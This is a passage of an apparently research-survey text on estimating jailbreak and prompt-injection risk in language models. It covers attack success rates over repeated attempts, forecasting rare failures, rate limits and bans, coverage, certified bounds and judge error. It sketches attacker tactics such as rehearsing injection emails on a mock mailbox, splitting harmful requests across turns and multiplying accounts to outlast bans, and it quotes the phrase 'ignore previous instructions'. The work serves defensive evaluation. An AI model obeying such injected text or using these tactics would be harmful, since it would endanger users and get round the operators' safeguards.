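The approximation is meaningless for a single attempt but accurate enough by *N* = 100. In the approximation, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of surviving goals by 10<sup>−*α*</sup>, which is about 0.4 here. A larger *α* therefore means that repeated attempts raise an attacker's success rate faster. (Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, but their formulas agree with this reading.) About 12% of the goals in this example have a success probability below 1 in 1,000, and these make up most of the goals that remain after 1,000 attempts.

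To use the method, a tester makes perhaps 100 attempts on each goal, counts the successes, and finds the *α* and *β* that make those counts most probable. The version that worked best in most of the experiments then starts from the measured ASR@n, where *n* is the number of attempts in the test, and uses only *α* to extrapolate:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

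With a fixed total number of attempts, testing more goals is usually better than testing each one very thoroughly. In the simulation with *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4, about ten attempts per goal gave the most precise estimate of *α*.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, with three automated attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which makes twelve combinations. For each one they ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000, then tried to predict it from 100 of those attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction says 1.25, but the twelve individual errors average 1.66, as the abstract says.)

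The comparison method had an average error of 12.04 points. It put each request's observed success rate into the retry formula, so it treated a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that could never succeed. It was therefore bound to miss many of the successes between the 100th and 1,000th attempts.

Six of the twelve true values were above 97%, where there is little room to be wrong in percentage points, so an error of 1.66 points is less reassuring than it sounds. In one of those cases, SABER predicted that 3.6% of requests would survive 1,000 attempts, but only 1.3% did. A company relying on that prediction would overestimate the number of requests its model can withstand by a factor of 2.7. With 159 requests, 1.3% is only about two requests, so chance plays a large part in the figure.

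The experiments also showed that an attack with a higher success rate on a single attempt can have a lower one over many attempts. Judging from the fitted distributions, an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that uses a trained model to write additions to the prompt had a single-attempt success rate of about 27%, compared with about 15% for random changes to the prompt's letters. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken the trained attacker, and at 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. Retrying helped the trained attacker less because its successes were concentrated on requests that were easy for it.

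### Does the Beta distribution fit?

Feng and colleagues checked the fit statistically and found it acceptable in nine of the twelve combinations. Of the twelve forecasts of ASR@1000, nine were too low and two were too high, so the errors mostly understated the risk.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a likely reason. It reports 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench requests, using small random distortions of the prompt. The exponent *α* kept rising, whereas under a Beta distribution it is the same at every large *N*. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. If this rise is the reason, a line fitted to the first 100 attempts will tend to overestimate how many requests still fail after thousands.

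In Biroli's alternative model, the success probabilities roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This model has fewer extremely hard requests than one with a Beta distribution. Biroli fitted both models to at most 100 distorted prompts per request and compared their forecasts for up to 10,000. The Beta forecasts of the share of surviving requests were off by a factor of about 1.6 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on another, while the log-normal forecasts were off by about 1.2 on both. The log-normal model also did better with a stricter judge. The stricter judge matters because the hardest requests determine ASR@N when *N* is large. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 hand-checked successes that the main judge alone had flagged were harmful.

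*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a different misfit. Some requests in the data succeeded on nearly every attempt, and many never succeeded in 100 attempts. A single Beta distribution could not represent this two-peaked pattern.

Forecasts far beyond the number of attempts tested depend heavily on whether the requests that never succeeded are impossible or just very hard. An ordinary Beta distribution implies that every request eventually succeeds. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues allow for a share *π* of requests that never do, so that ASR@N levels off at 1 − *π*. But a test with 100 attempts can't distinguish the two kinds of request, because 100 failures in a row are about equally likely whether the success probability is zero or one in 100,000. An attacker with a million attempts would never succeed on the first kind but would almost always succeed on the second.

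### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

ASR@N describes an attacker who keeps trying to reach the same goal. A developer about to release a model faces a different problem, because millions of people will send different queries, a few of which may be far more dangerous than anything in the test set. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how common various behaviours are under realistic prompts, but it loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

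*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast rare failures before they occur. The method starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. This can be informative even when testing has produced no failures, because two queries that have both produced only refusals could have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion.

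The highest elicitation probability among *n* queries is the *worst-query risk*. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues give each test query a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with *p* and can take any value from minus to plus infinity. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above *ψ* is close to a straight line when *ψ* is high:

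$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rare. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. The score that one query in *n* should exceed is the value at which *S* = 1/*n*, so

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast.

As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10<sup>−6</sup> and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10<sup>−4</sup>. Going from the worst of 100 queries to the worst of 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two thirds, and on a straight line every further tenfold increase does the same. The next exponents are −2.67 and −1.78, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. At these rates,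 an attacker could reproduce the failure in an afternoon, even though it would almost never appear in the test.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used an AI model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they measured the probability that two Claude models, and the base models Anthropic trained them from, would answer with one particular harmful sentence. Measuring this takes little compute because it doesn't require sampling any answers. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

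The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The probability of one exact sentence is also only a stand-in for the probability of a useful answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some query in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this correctly 75% of the time.

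A deployment can also be risky without any especially bad query. If users send *n* different queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

which Jones and colleagues call the *aggregate risk*. Ten thousand queries with a 1 in 10,000 chance each give an aggregate risk of 63%. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, about half that of the simpler method.

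### When the test set lacks a kind of query

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and all the queries about a given substance came from a single template, so they were less varied than real users' queries.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

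Their explanation is that deployment can contain a rare kind of query that is missing from the test set. To show this, they built a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Extending a line through the scores of the ordinary prompts couldn't help, because those scores contained no information about the optimised ones.

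The fitted line describes only the common part of the mixture. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that the fitting procedure tends to make forecasts slightly too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. On WildChat, errors that made forecasts too low evidently outweighed this bias.

The forecasts got worse still when the test and deployment prompts came from different sources. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They propose training the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. In their main experiments, this reduced the squared error on new prompts by factors of 14 to 60, but the training requires examples of the rare queries or similar ones.

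Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query with no adversarial intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently.

### Measuring a rare failure with fewer samples

Forecasts of this kind need good estimates of small probabilities, and plain repetition is expensive. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, a standard method for rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered copy, and then correct for the alteration. If *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>k</sub>* are the sampled answers and *h*(*y*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

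$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered copy gives it once in ten. The answer will appear about 50 times in 500 samples from the altered copy. Each appearance counts as 0.001 of a success, because the original model is a thousand times less likely to produce it. The total is 0.05 successes in 500 samples, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. The answer would most likely not have appeared in 500 samples from the original model.

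On the models they tested, this matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method alters the model's internal activations, so outsiders who can only query a hosted model can't use it. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately causing many failures could be dangerous even during a test if the behaviour is severe enough.

### Attempts that are not independent

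The retry formula overstates an attacker's chances if the attempts can all fail for the same reason. For example, half of all wordings of a request might have a 2% chance of success and the other half none. An attacker who uses a new random wording each time then has a 1% chance per attempt and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 43% chance, because half of the wordings never work. Biroli proves more generally that repeating one variant never does better on average than trying the same number of independently chosen ones.

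An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula predicts. With a constant success probability of 0.1%, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns something in the first 50 attempts that raises the probability to 2% for the other 50, that chance rises to 65%. SABER assumes that each request's success probability stays fixed, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve step by step. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real ones may.

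The defender can also change the probabilities. If a company adjusts its filters halfway through, a forecast based on the first half no longer applies. Feng and colleagues therefore describe *α* and *β* as properties of a particular set of requests, attack, model and judge, so testers must re-estimate them when any of these changes.

### Rate limits and bans

Neither SABER nor the forecasts of Jones and colleagues include anything that stops an attacker from trying again. A company that hosts a model can limit how many messages an account sends and close accounts that look malicious.

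A rate limit mainly slows an attacker down. If each account can send 50 messages a day, 1,000 attempts take 20 days with one account but only one day with 20 accounts. The delay is most useful if the company uses the time, for example to detect the attempts.

Bans put a cap on *N*. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of getting the account banned. Every attempt then ends in a success, a ban, or neither, and if it ends in neither the attacker is back in the same position as before. The chance that a success comes before the ban is

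$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

If *d* is 5%, an attack that works on 10% of attempts has a 69% chance of succeeding before the ban. The chance is 17% for an attack that works on 1% of attempts and 2% for one that works on 0.1%. Bans are therefore most effective against rare failures that take many attempts to appear. When *p* is small, each account gives the attacker about 1/*d* attempts, or 20 in this example. With ten accounts, the chance of success rises to 84% for the 1% attack and 18% for the 0.1% attack, so the cost of a new account matters as much as the quality of the detection.

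With good public figures for *d*, researchers could convert ASR@N into a better estimate of a real attacker's chances, but companies have reasons not to publish them. Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests with each of three attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, about 4.8 million in total, which gives a small hint about how high *N* can go. At least some users can apparently send harmful requests on that scale, though several of the researchers worked at Microsoft and may have had better access than an ordinary customer.

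When anyone can download a model's weights, the company has no account to ban, and the number of attempts depends only on how much computing time the attacker will pay for. The email assistant is an intermediate case. The company can't ban the attacker from the assistant, because the attacker is a stranger who writes to one of its users. A spam filter might block most of the emails after the first few. But the attacker could buy a subscription, set up a mailbox full of invented messages, try out hundreds of emails there, and send the victim only the one that worked best.

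## Inputs that cannot be enumerated

An attacker can try hundreds of emails on their own mailbox to find one that works. To show that no such email exists, a tester would have to check every possible email or find a reason why checking a few is enough.

### How many inputs there are

A vocabulary of |*V*| tokens allows |*V*|<sup>*C*</sup> different inputs of *C* tokens. The table shows how fast this number grows with *C* for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

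| Input | What can vary | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Email of 100 tokens (about 75 words) | Each token is any of the 50,000 | 10<sup>470</sup> |
| Email of 100 tokens | Each token is one of two sensible choices | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Conversation of five questions | Each question comes from a list of 100 | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Small colour image (224 × 224 pixels) | Each pixel has 256 levels of red, green and blue | 10<sup>362,507</sup> |

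Almost all the emails in the first row are gibberish, but leaving those out still leaves too many to test. A machine that tested a billion emails a second would need about 40 trillion years to test each email in the second row just once.

Even the ten billion conversations in the third row would take 317 years to test at one per second. The model's answers also vary randomly and become part of the input to the next question, so the same five questions can lead to many different conversations. Files can mix text and images freely, and a web search can return any page on the internet.

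Ordinary programs also have too many inputs to list. If the web shop's search box accepts 100 characters from the 95 on an English keyboard, there are about 10<sup>198</sup> possible searches. Testers cope because the program handles most of them the same way.

### Measuring how much a test has covered

A program has a finite number of lines and branches, the points where it takes one path or another. Line coverage is the share of lines that at least one test has run, and branch coverage is the same for branches. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), these measures are used to check that each part of the program's logic is exercised by at least one test input. Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, since a line can work for one input and fail for another. But testers can see which branches no test has reached and try those next.

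These measures are nearly useless for a language model. The software does much the same arithmetic whatever the text is, so a single "hello" runs most of the code. Researchers have therefore tried to count neurons, the small units inside a network that each output a number. In the simplest version, which a system called DeepXplore introduced in 2017, a test set *D* covers a neuron *u* if the neuron's output *f<sub>u</sub>* reaches some threshold *t* for at least one input. If *U* is the set of all neurons,

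$$\text{coverage}(D) = \frac{\text{number of } u \in U \text{ with } \max_{x \in D} f_u(x) \ge t}{|U|}$$

High neuron coverage proved too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100% of a network's neurons, and its own tests still found odd behaviour after coverage had reached 100%.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested this and more elaborate criteria on five language models. Coverage tracked one kind of test-set diversity in 26 of 33 configurations and another in 30, but it was a poor guide to errors. Inputs that made a model err added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the coverage gain came from the inputs being new.

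A better way of counting neurons might not help either. Neurons reflect what the model learned in training, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set with high coverage may have the same gaps as the training data.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) offers some evidence on the other side. It found clear differences in neuron coverage between normal queries and jailbreaks, and proposed using them to detect jailbreaks and to decide which tests to run first. Both uses seem sensible, but a tester can't use either to decide when to stop testing.

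Researchers who build automated red-teaming tools use the word "coverage" differently. *AutoPI* (2026) reports the share of injection techniques in its catalogue that succeeded at least once. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a run activates. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) combines nine risk categories with twelve attack strategies, and its first 500 successful attacks included every category and every strategy.

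These scores are hard to interpret as measures of thoroughness. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), which counts successes across policy categories, notes that a high score can mean either a better attack method or a less safe model. By the same logic, a low score can mean either a safe model or a test that wasn't thorough. Researchers also choose the categories themselves, unlike the list of branches, which comes from the program. A technique nobody has thought of therefore doesn't lower the score.

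### Similar inputs can behave differently

Software testers often test one input in place of many similar ones. If a search box handles "red shoes" correctly, it will almost certainly handle "blue shoes" too, because the same code processes both.

This shortcut doesn't work for language models. *AutoPI* cites evidence that phrasing alone strongly affects attack success in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and Angell and colleagues found differences of several orders of magnitude between rewordings of a harmful request. Models can also respond differently to identical wording. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, found that models often refused a harmful question on its own but answered it in the middle of a conversation, sometimes when the other questions had little to do with it.

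It isn't even clear what "nearby" should mean for text. "Forward this to Anna" and "Don't forward this to Anna" differ by one word but ask for opposite things, while a request and its Finnish translation mean the same thing but may have no words in common. For images, distance in pixel values is at least a usable measure, because a small change to every pixel usually leaves the picture looking the same to people.

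### The argument of Rando and colleagues

Research on image classifiers shows that a problem can be tractable despite a huge number of possible inputs. An attacker can alter a 224 × 224 image in more than 10<sup>185,000</sup> ways, even under the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. But the attacker has a clear goal, a wrong label, and an efficient way to search within the limit.

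Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models has lost these advantages. They point out that "harmful" is vague, that the input has no limit, and that some researchers now let the attacker retrain the model as well. Letting an attacker retrain an image classifier would have been pointless, since anyone can train a classifier to be wrong.

Searching for attacks has also become harder. An image classifier's error changes smoothly with the pixel values, so an attacker can calculate how to adjust each pixel to increase the error, then repeat. A prompt can't be adjusted gradually in this way because it consists of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between "send" and "delete". Harmfulness also has no formula that a search could maximise, so researchers often maximise the probability that the answer starts with something like "Sure, I can help you with that". Rando and colleagues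 describe the resulting search as close to random, and cite work from 2024 in which people found stronger attacks than programs did. If an automated search finds nothing, the search may simply have been weak.

Defenders have a similar problem. For image classifiers, researchers devised certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within some limit can alter the label. It's unclear what such a proof would cover for a chatbot, because there is no agreed limit on the input. Chatbot defences are also harder to evaluate, partly because they have to leave the model useful. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, and no single accuracy score measures how much usefulness a less extreme defence removes.

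Rando and colleagues are pessimistic partly because of the field's history. After a decade of work, researchers still have largely not solved the problem of defending image models against altered pixels, even though it is easier than defending language models.

One objection they consider is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should never give instructions for explosives, whatever the context. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average but see little improvement against the worst attacks.

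The strongest reply to that last point comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, so they measure something close to the worst case. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that an expert needed 40 times as long to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse in the later model. This measurement did not require enumerating inputs, and a 40-fold increase in effort would matter a great deal to many attackers.

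AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The gains are also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The reply is therefore a good objection to the claim that progress can't be measured, at least where developers have made the most effort, but it gives much less reason to think that a model has no serious weakness left.

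### Reading documents and using tools

Red Hat notes that a model on its own has only one entry point, its input. In a product, many people can write to that input. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, log entries and database records among the places where an attacker's instructions can arrive.

The email assistant reads the text of new messages, their attachments, and the older messages quoted underneath. When it searches the mailbox, it may also retrieve an email that an attacker sent last year. If the company lets it browse the web, anyone who can edit a page it visits is also a possible attacker.

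The model also reads the attacker's email along with other emails. If the user asks for a summary of 20 emails, they can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways, and their contents differ for every user and every day. A success rate measured on one mock mailbox may not hold for another, and the only way to find out how much the other emails affect it is to vary them.

Tools add further possibilities. If the assistant can read, search or send at each step, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible sequences of ten actions. Each search also returns new text, which affects the next step.

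Tools make a successful attack more harmful, but designers can list what the tools allow. David C suggests assuming that a prompt injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For the email assistant, this means listing what someone could do by searching the mailbox and sending mail. The list is short and alarming, and it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email.

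### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Once the web shop uses a parameterised query, none of the 10<sup>198</sup> possible searches can change the database command, so nobody needs to test them one by one.

Developers who build on a language model usually join the instructions and the untrusted text into one prompt. They can put tags around an email to mark it as data, and David C thinks this makes attacks harder. But the tags are tokens too, and how much difference they make depends on the model's training. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because there are infinitely many ways to reword them.

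He prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges. Programmers can normally correct a confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for one. He also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

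The best answer to this is to put the separation outside the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues that uses two models and an ordinary program:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no access to tools.
3. The program carries out the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every use of a tool.

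If the user asks the email assistant for a summary, the plan has no forwarding step, and an email can't add one. If the user asks to send a document to a colleague, the rules can block an address that came from a stranger's email. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, with comparable task performance.

With this design, testers can check the program and its rules with the usual methods, much as they can for SQL injection. But an email could still make the second model write a false summary, and users sometimes deliberately let an email determine what happens, as in "do what Anna asks in her last email". The design also does little about jailbreaks, because it trusts the user's request.

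### What a statistical guarantee covers

Testers who can't check every input can still draw some at random and calculate a bound on the risk. Wang and colleagues did this for conversations about catastrophic harms, with a method called C3LLM. They used 28 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario, language models wrote 100 questions related to a harmful goal but less harmful than asking for it directly. A conversation consisted of five questions, so each scenario had up to 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion, possible conversations.

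The researchers then defined four probability distributions over these conversations:

- Random questions, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak text in front of it.
- A path on which each question is similar in meaning to the one before.
- A path of the same kind that ends with a question close to the harmful goal.
- An adaptive path that moves towards the goal when the model answers and backs away when it refuses.

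For each scenario and distribution, they drew 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer. As in an opinion poll, the width of the interval depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, so it doesn't matter that 50 is a tiny fraction of ten billion.

The table shows the median limits for cybercrime under two of the distributions, in percent.

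| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Path ending near the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 54.3–81.3 |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 53.3–80.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 43.2–71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 30.9–59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 19.5–46.7 |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 |

The choice of distribution makes a large difference, and which one gives worse results depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with the jailbreak texts, while Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b did worse on the adaptive path towards the goal. For DeepSeek-R1 on chemical and biological weapons, the median interval was 55.4–82.1% with the jailbreak texts and 21.2–48.8% on the adaptive path. These intervals don't overlap, even though the model and the list of questions were the same.

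Conversations were also much riskier than single questions. When Wang and colleagues sent DeepSeek-R1 the cybercrime questions one at a time, the share of harmful answers was more than five percentage points below the guaranteed lower limit in 157 of 160 cases. The difference is partly expected, because a conversation with five questions has five chances to produce a harmful answer. When they used fixed conversations of five questions instead, the share was that far below the limit in only 22 cases.

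The guarantee holds for someone who draws conversations from the chosen distribution, which an attacker has no reason to do. Let *π*(*x*) be the probability of conversation *x* under that distribution, and *s*(*x*) the chance that it produces a catastrophic answer. The interval is for the average

$$p = \sum_x \pi(x)\, s(x)$$

An attacker chooses conversations with different probabilities *q*(*x*). If *q*(*x*) is never more than *M* times *π*(*x*), then

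$$\sum_x q(x)\, s(x) \le M p$$

With no catastrophic answers in 50 conversations, the upper limit for *p* is 7.1%. This limit is useless against an attacker who favours some conversations by a factor of 15, because 15 × 7.1% is more than 100%. If all ten billion conversations are equally likely, an attacker who always sends the same one favours it by a factor of ten billion.

Suppose 1,000 of the ten billion always work. The true value of *p* is then one in ten million, and a sample of 50 will almost certainly contain none of the 1,000. But an attacker who finds one succeeds every time. If the attacker asks a question that isn't among the 100, *π*(*x*) is zero and the bound doesn't apply.

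Other guarantees have similar conditions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of attacks a filter misses, assuming the test attacks are independent draws from the distribution it certifies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers found to prove a lower limit on the probability of harmful output, but only for one fixed prompt at a time.

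*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to extend guarantees from single turns to whole conversations. Multiplying the single-turn bounds reduces a guarantee of 99% per turn to about 61% over 50 turns. The paper's method gives tighter bounds by grouping similar conversation states. The simple version needs a bound that holds in every state the conversation can reach, so it has the same problem of covering them all.

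Random samples are more useful for estimating harm in ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, requires test inputs to represent those the model will receive after release. A company can come close to this for its ordinary users by sampling past conversations. Kaur then asks how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. If a model passes all 520 tests, that result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

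## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every success rate in the previous sections depends on a person or program sorting outputs into successes and failures. This is fairly easy for the email assistant, because a program can search the mock mailbox's outgoing mail for the salary email, regardless of what the assistant tells the user. Once the tester has decided how to classify a few borderline cases, such as a message with only half the figures, anyone who applies the same rule will get the same count.

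A harmful answer leaves no change that a program can check for, because any harm comes later, if someone uses the answer. Testers have to judge the text itself, and they disagree about what it must contain for the attack to count as a success. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes definitions that range from accepting any answer that isn't a refusal to requiring one that is correct, complete and usable. Under the loosest definition, a recipe for an explosive counts as a success even if the explosive could never explode. That definition may suit a company checking whether its model follows company policy, but estimating harm requires something closer to the strictest one.

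### Kinds of judge

The cheapest way to decide whether an attack succeeded is to apply a keyword rule. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as a jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, doesn't begin with an error or blocking message, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. This rule costs nothing and always gives the same result for the same response, so the researchers could apply it to about 215,000 responses. But a rule like this wrongly counts it as a success when someone asks how to pick a lock and the model replies with a history of locks. It also misses an answer that begins with an apology and then gives the instructions.

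A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples solely to classify whether an attack succeeded. The classifier in the HarmBench benchmark, based on Llama 2 13B, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and a response, and outputs yes or no for whether the response shows that behaviour.

Testers can also give a general-purpose model written instructions for judging. Some ask it for a single verdict, while others break the task into parts. StrongREJECT's judge first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The JADES method splits the request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

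Human verdicts are the usual standard for checking other ways of judging attacks, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), pairs of people sorted responses into six categories and chose the same category for 85% of one model's responses and 79% of another's.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. JADES did best, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT was second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The researchers who designed JADES also built the first set, so its labels may reflect their idea of success, but JADES also did best on the second set, which they didn't build.

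High agreement with the labels can be misleading when most attacks fail. On the second set, the JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time. But only 73 of the 330 responses were successes, so a judge that marked every response as a failure would have agreed 77.9% of the time. When the JailbreakBench judge marked a response as a success, it was correct only 64.7% of the time.

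### How judge errors change the success rate

A judge can make two kinds of error, so we need two numbers to describe its accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that the judge reports a success when the attack succeeded. The false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that the judge reports a success when the attack failed.

Let *α* be the true success rate in a test with one attempt per goal. A share *α* of the attempts succeed, and the judge reports a fraction TPR of these. The other 1 − *α* fail, and the judge reports a fraction FPR of these as successes anyway. The expected ASR is the sum:

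$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In the example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The TPR and FPR in the table follow from the other figures.

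| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because of the judge. Using more test prompts would make the 46% and 60% figures more precise, but it would not remove the difference caused by the judge.

Judges treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report by Andriushchenko and colleagues that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of answering safely, which two judges often mistook for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a result in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the order reversed, with rates of 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

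A judge that misses fewer harmful answers can also wrongly flag more harmless ones. In the human check for *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns, the classifier Llama Guard tended to mark answers as unsafe. This improved its agreement with people on the harmful answers, but it also mislabelled many harmless ones and had a higher false positive rate than a GPT judge.

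False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The expected reported ASR is 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, which is nearly six times the true rate. The judge labels about 95% of outputs correctly, but only about 15% of the successes it reports are real (its precision).

### Correcting the rate

If we know the two error rates, we can solve the formula for *α*:

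$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. To estimate the judge's error rates, testers need a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

As an example, suppose a judge reports success for 20% of 1,000 outputs. People separately label 100 successes and 100 failures, and the judge flags 90 of the successes and 10 of the failures. The corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 12.5%. Its variance is approximately

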